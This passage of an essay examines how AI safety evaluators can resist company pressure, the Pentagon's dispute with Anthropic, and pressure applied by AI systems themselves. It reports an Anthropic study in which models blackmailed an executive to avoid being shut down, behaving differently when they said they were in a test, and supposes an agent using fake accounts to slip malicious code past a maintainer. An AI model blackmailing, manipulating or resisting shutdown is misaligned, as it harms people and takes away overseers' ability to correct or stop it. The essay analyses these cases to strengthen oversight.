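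Critics mostly object to the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave the company with the final say over so much of what is investigated. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety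 Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers were concerned the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

### Which terms bind the company in advance?

A company that expects good news can easily promise its evaluators freedom, but it may want to take the promise back once it sees a bad finding. The same time inconsistency undermines a government's pledge not to pay ransoms. A contract term protects an evaluator best if the company gives up the decision before it sees the finding.

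| Term | When the company decides | The evaluator's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings | Before the work | Publish |
| Anthropic can redact set categories | Categories before, redactions after | Object in public |
| Anthropic approves first-tier reports | After the finding | None stated |
| OpenAI confirms what employees told Apollo | After the finding | Find other proof, or disclose the refusal |
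| OpenAI answers Transluce's requests for access | During the work | Publish the request and the answer |
| Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | Before the work | Tell the board committee |
| OpenAI agrees the scope of later assessments | Possibly after the first results | Negotiate |

METR's right to publish is the strongest of these terms. The restriction on internal-only models is also set in advance, but it requires the evaluator to stay silent. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that OpenAI never released, the board committee would know about it but the public wouldn't.

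The rights to complain in public work like the penalty *R* for breaking a pledge. OpenAI can still refuse to confirm what an employee said, but readers will then learn that it refused. How much this deters the company depends on how many people are paying attention and on whether a refusal looks suspicious. A company that often refuses for good reasons can hide a bad refusal among the justified ones.

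The last row is the weakest point in these arrangements. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Even when an evaluator has the right to publish one report, the company can refuse the next assessment, so an evaluator who hopes for another has the same reason to be gentle that METR and Redwood described.

### A government's ultimatum to Anthropic

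Anthropic was a supplier to the Department of Defense, but their dispute was over the company's judgment of what its model could safely do. In 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company permit every lawful use, and set a deadline of 27 February.

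Officials threatened to cancel the contract and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also threatened to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because officials were treating Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

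The government carried out much of what it had threatened. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had likely punished Anthropic unlawfully for criticising it in public. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

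The department argued that elected governments and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a private vendor should not be able to veto a lawful operation. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

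Cancelling the contract was close to hard bargaining, because a customer who won't accept a supplier's terms may take its business elsewhere. Telling other companies to drop Anthropic went much further, because it would have left Anthropic worse off than if it had never dealt with the department, which is the baseline described at the start of this discussion.

Anthropic had made its limits known beforehand, but the department threatened it anyway. The department may have doubted that the company would hold out, or it may have wanted to show other suppliers what happens when they refuse. It also had a replacement available, which made the threat easier to carry out. The lawsuits then made it more difficult to carry out, but only after the damage had begun. A small nonprofit evaluator would find it much harder to fight a government in two courts.

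### When the AI system applies the pressure

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI agents would blackmail people. In the best-known scenario, from *Agentic Misalignment*, a model managing email at a fictional company read messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

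The design drew heavy criticism. The scenario gave the model a damaging secret, a deadline and few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the model might have treated blackmail as the obvious next step in the story. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said it knew of no such case in real use. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), criticized studies of AI scheming more broadly for relying too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions.

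One of Anthropic's own results bears on the objection that models were simply playing along with an obvious exercise. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. If it had been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it said it was in a test. But a model's remarks are not a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. The results show that these models could produce blackmail, but they provide very little evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

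An AI agent could also pressure people without threatening them. Suppose an agent tries to get malicious code into a software project by creating fake accounts to lobby its maintainer. The accounts could make the maintainer think that many people want the change when nobody does, and a maintainer who has sworn never to yield to threats could still be fooled. The better defence, as for AI judges under pressure, is to respond to evidence and ignore how many people are insisting. A maintainer who reads the code carefully can reject it however many accounts ask for it.

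### What a refusal policy for overseers would need

Evaluators need to settle the terms of publication before they start. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the delay should have a fixed end so that a company can't hold up the report by prolonging a dispute. For example, the company could have 30 days to request redactions, after which the evaluators would publish the report with any disputed passages blacked out.

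A written record of every requested change would help with subtler pressure. METR and Redwood could accept factual corrections and clearer wording without much risk. Changes of emphasis are harder to judge, so evaluators could list those, with the reason for each, in an appendix or in a file for an outside board. An evaluator tempted to soften a conclusion to keep future access would then have to record the change and the reason for it.

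Evaluators also need to refuse together, because companies choose among them. Suppose a company approaches four evaluators in turn, and each is 70% likely to insist on the right to publish. The chance that at least one gives way is 76%. If each is 90% likely to insist, that chance falls to 34%. The public letter is a start, but signing it doesn't stop an evaluator from accepting worse terms later. A law or an industry standard that set minimum terms would do more, because no evaluator could then accept weaker terms to win the work.

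Insurance or a shared fund could pay for evaluators' lawyers, and evaluators with many sources of income could bear to lose one company's work. Immunity for honest findings gives threatened officials some protection, as does having panels make decisions, and both measures could help evaluators too. Anonymity is less practical for evaluators who work in the company's own offices. Employees who speak to evaluators also need protection, such as an outside body that promptly reviews any dismissal.

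More than one person should be able to shut an AI system down. Blackmailing the executive in Anthropic's scenario would have achieved little if two colleagues had already been instructed to shut the system down as well. Employers could also promise not to punish staff for private matters that come out when they report blackmail. The secret could still embarrass the person, but they would not be fired over it.
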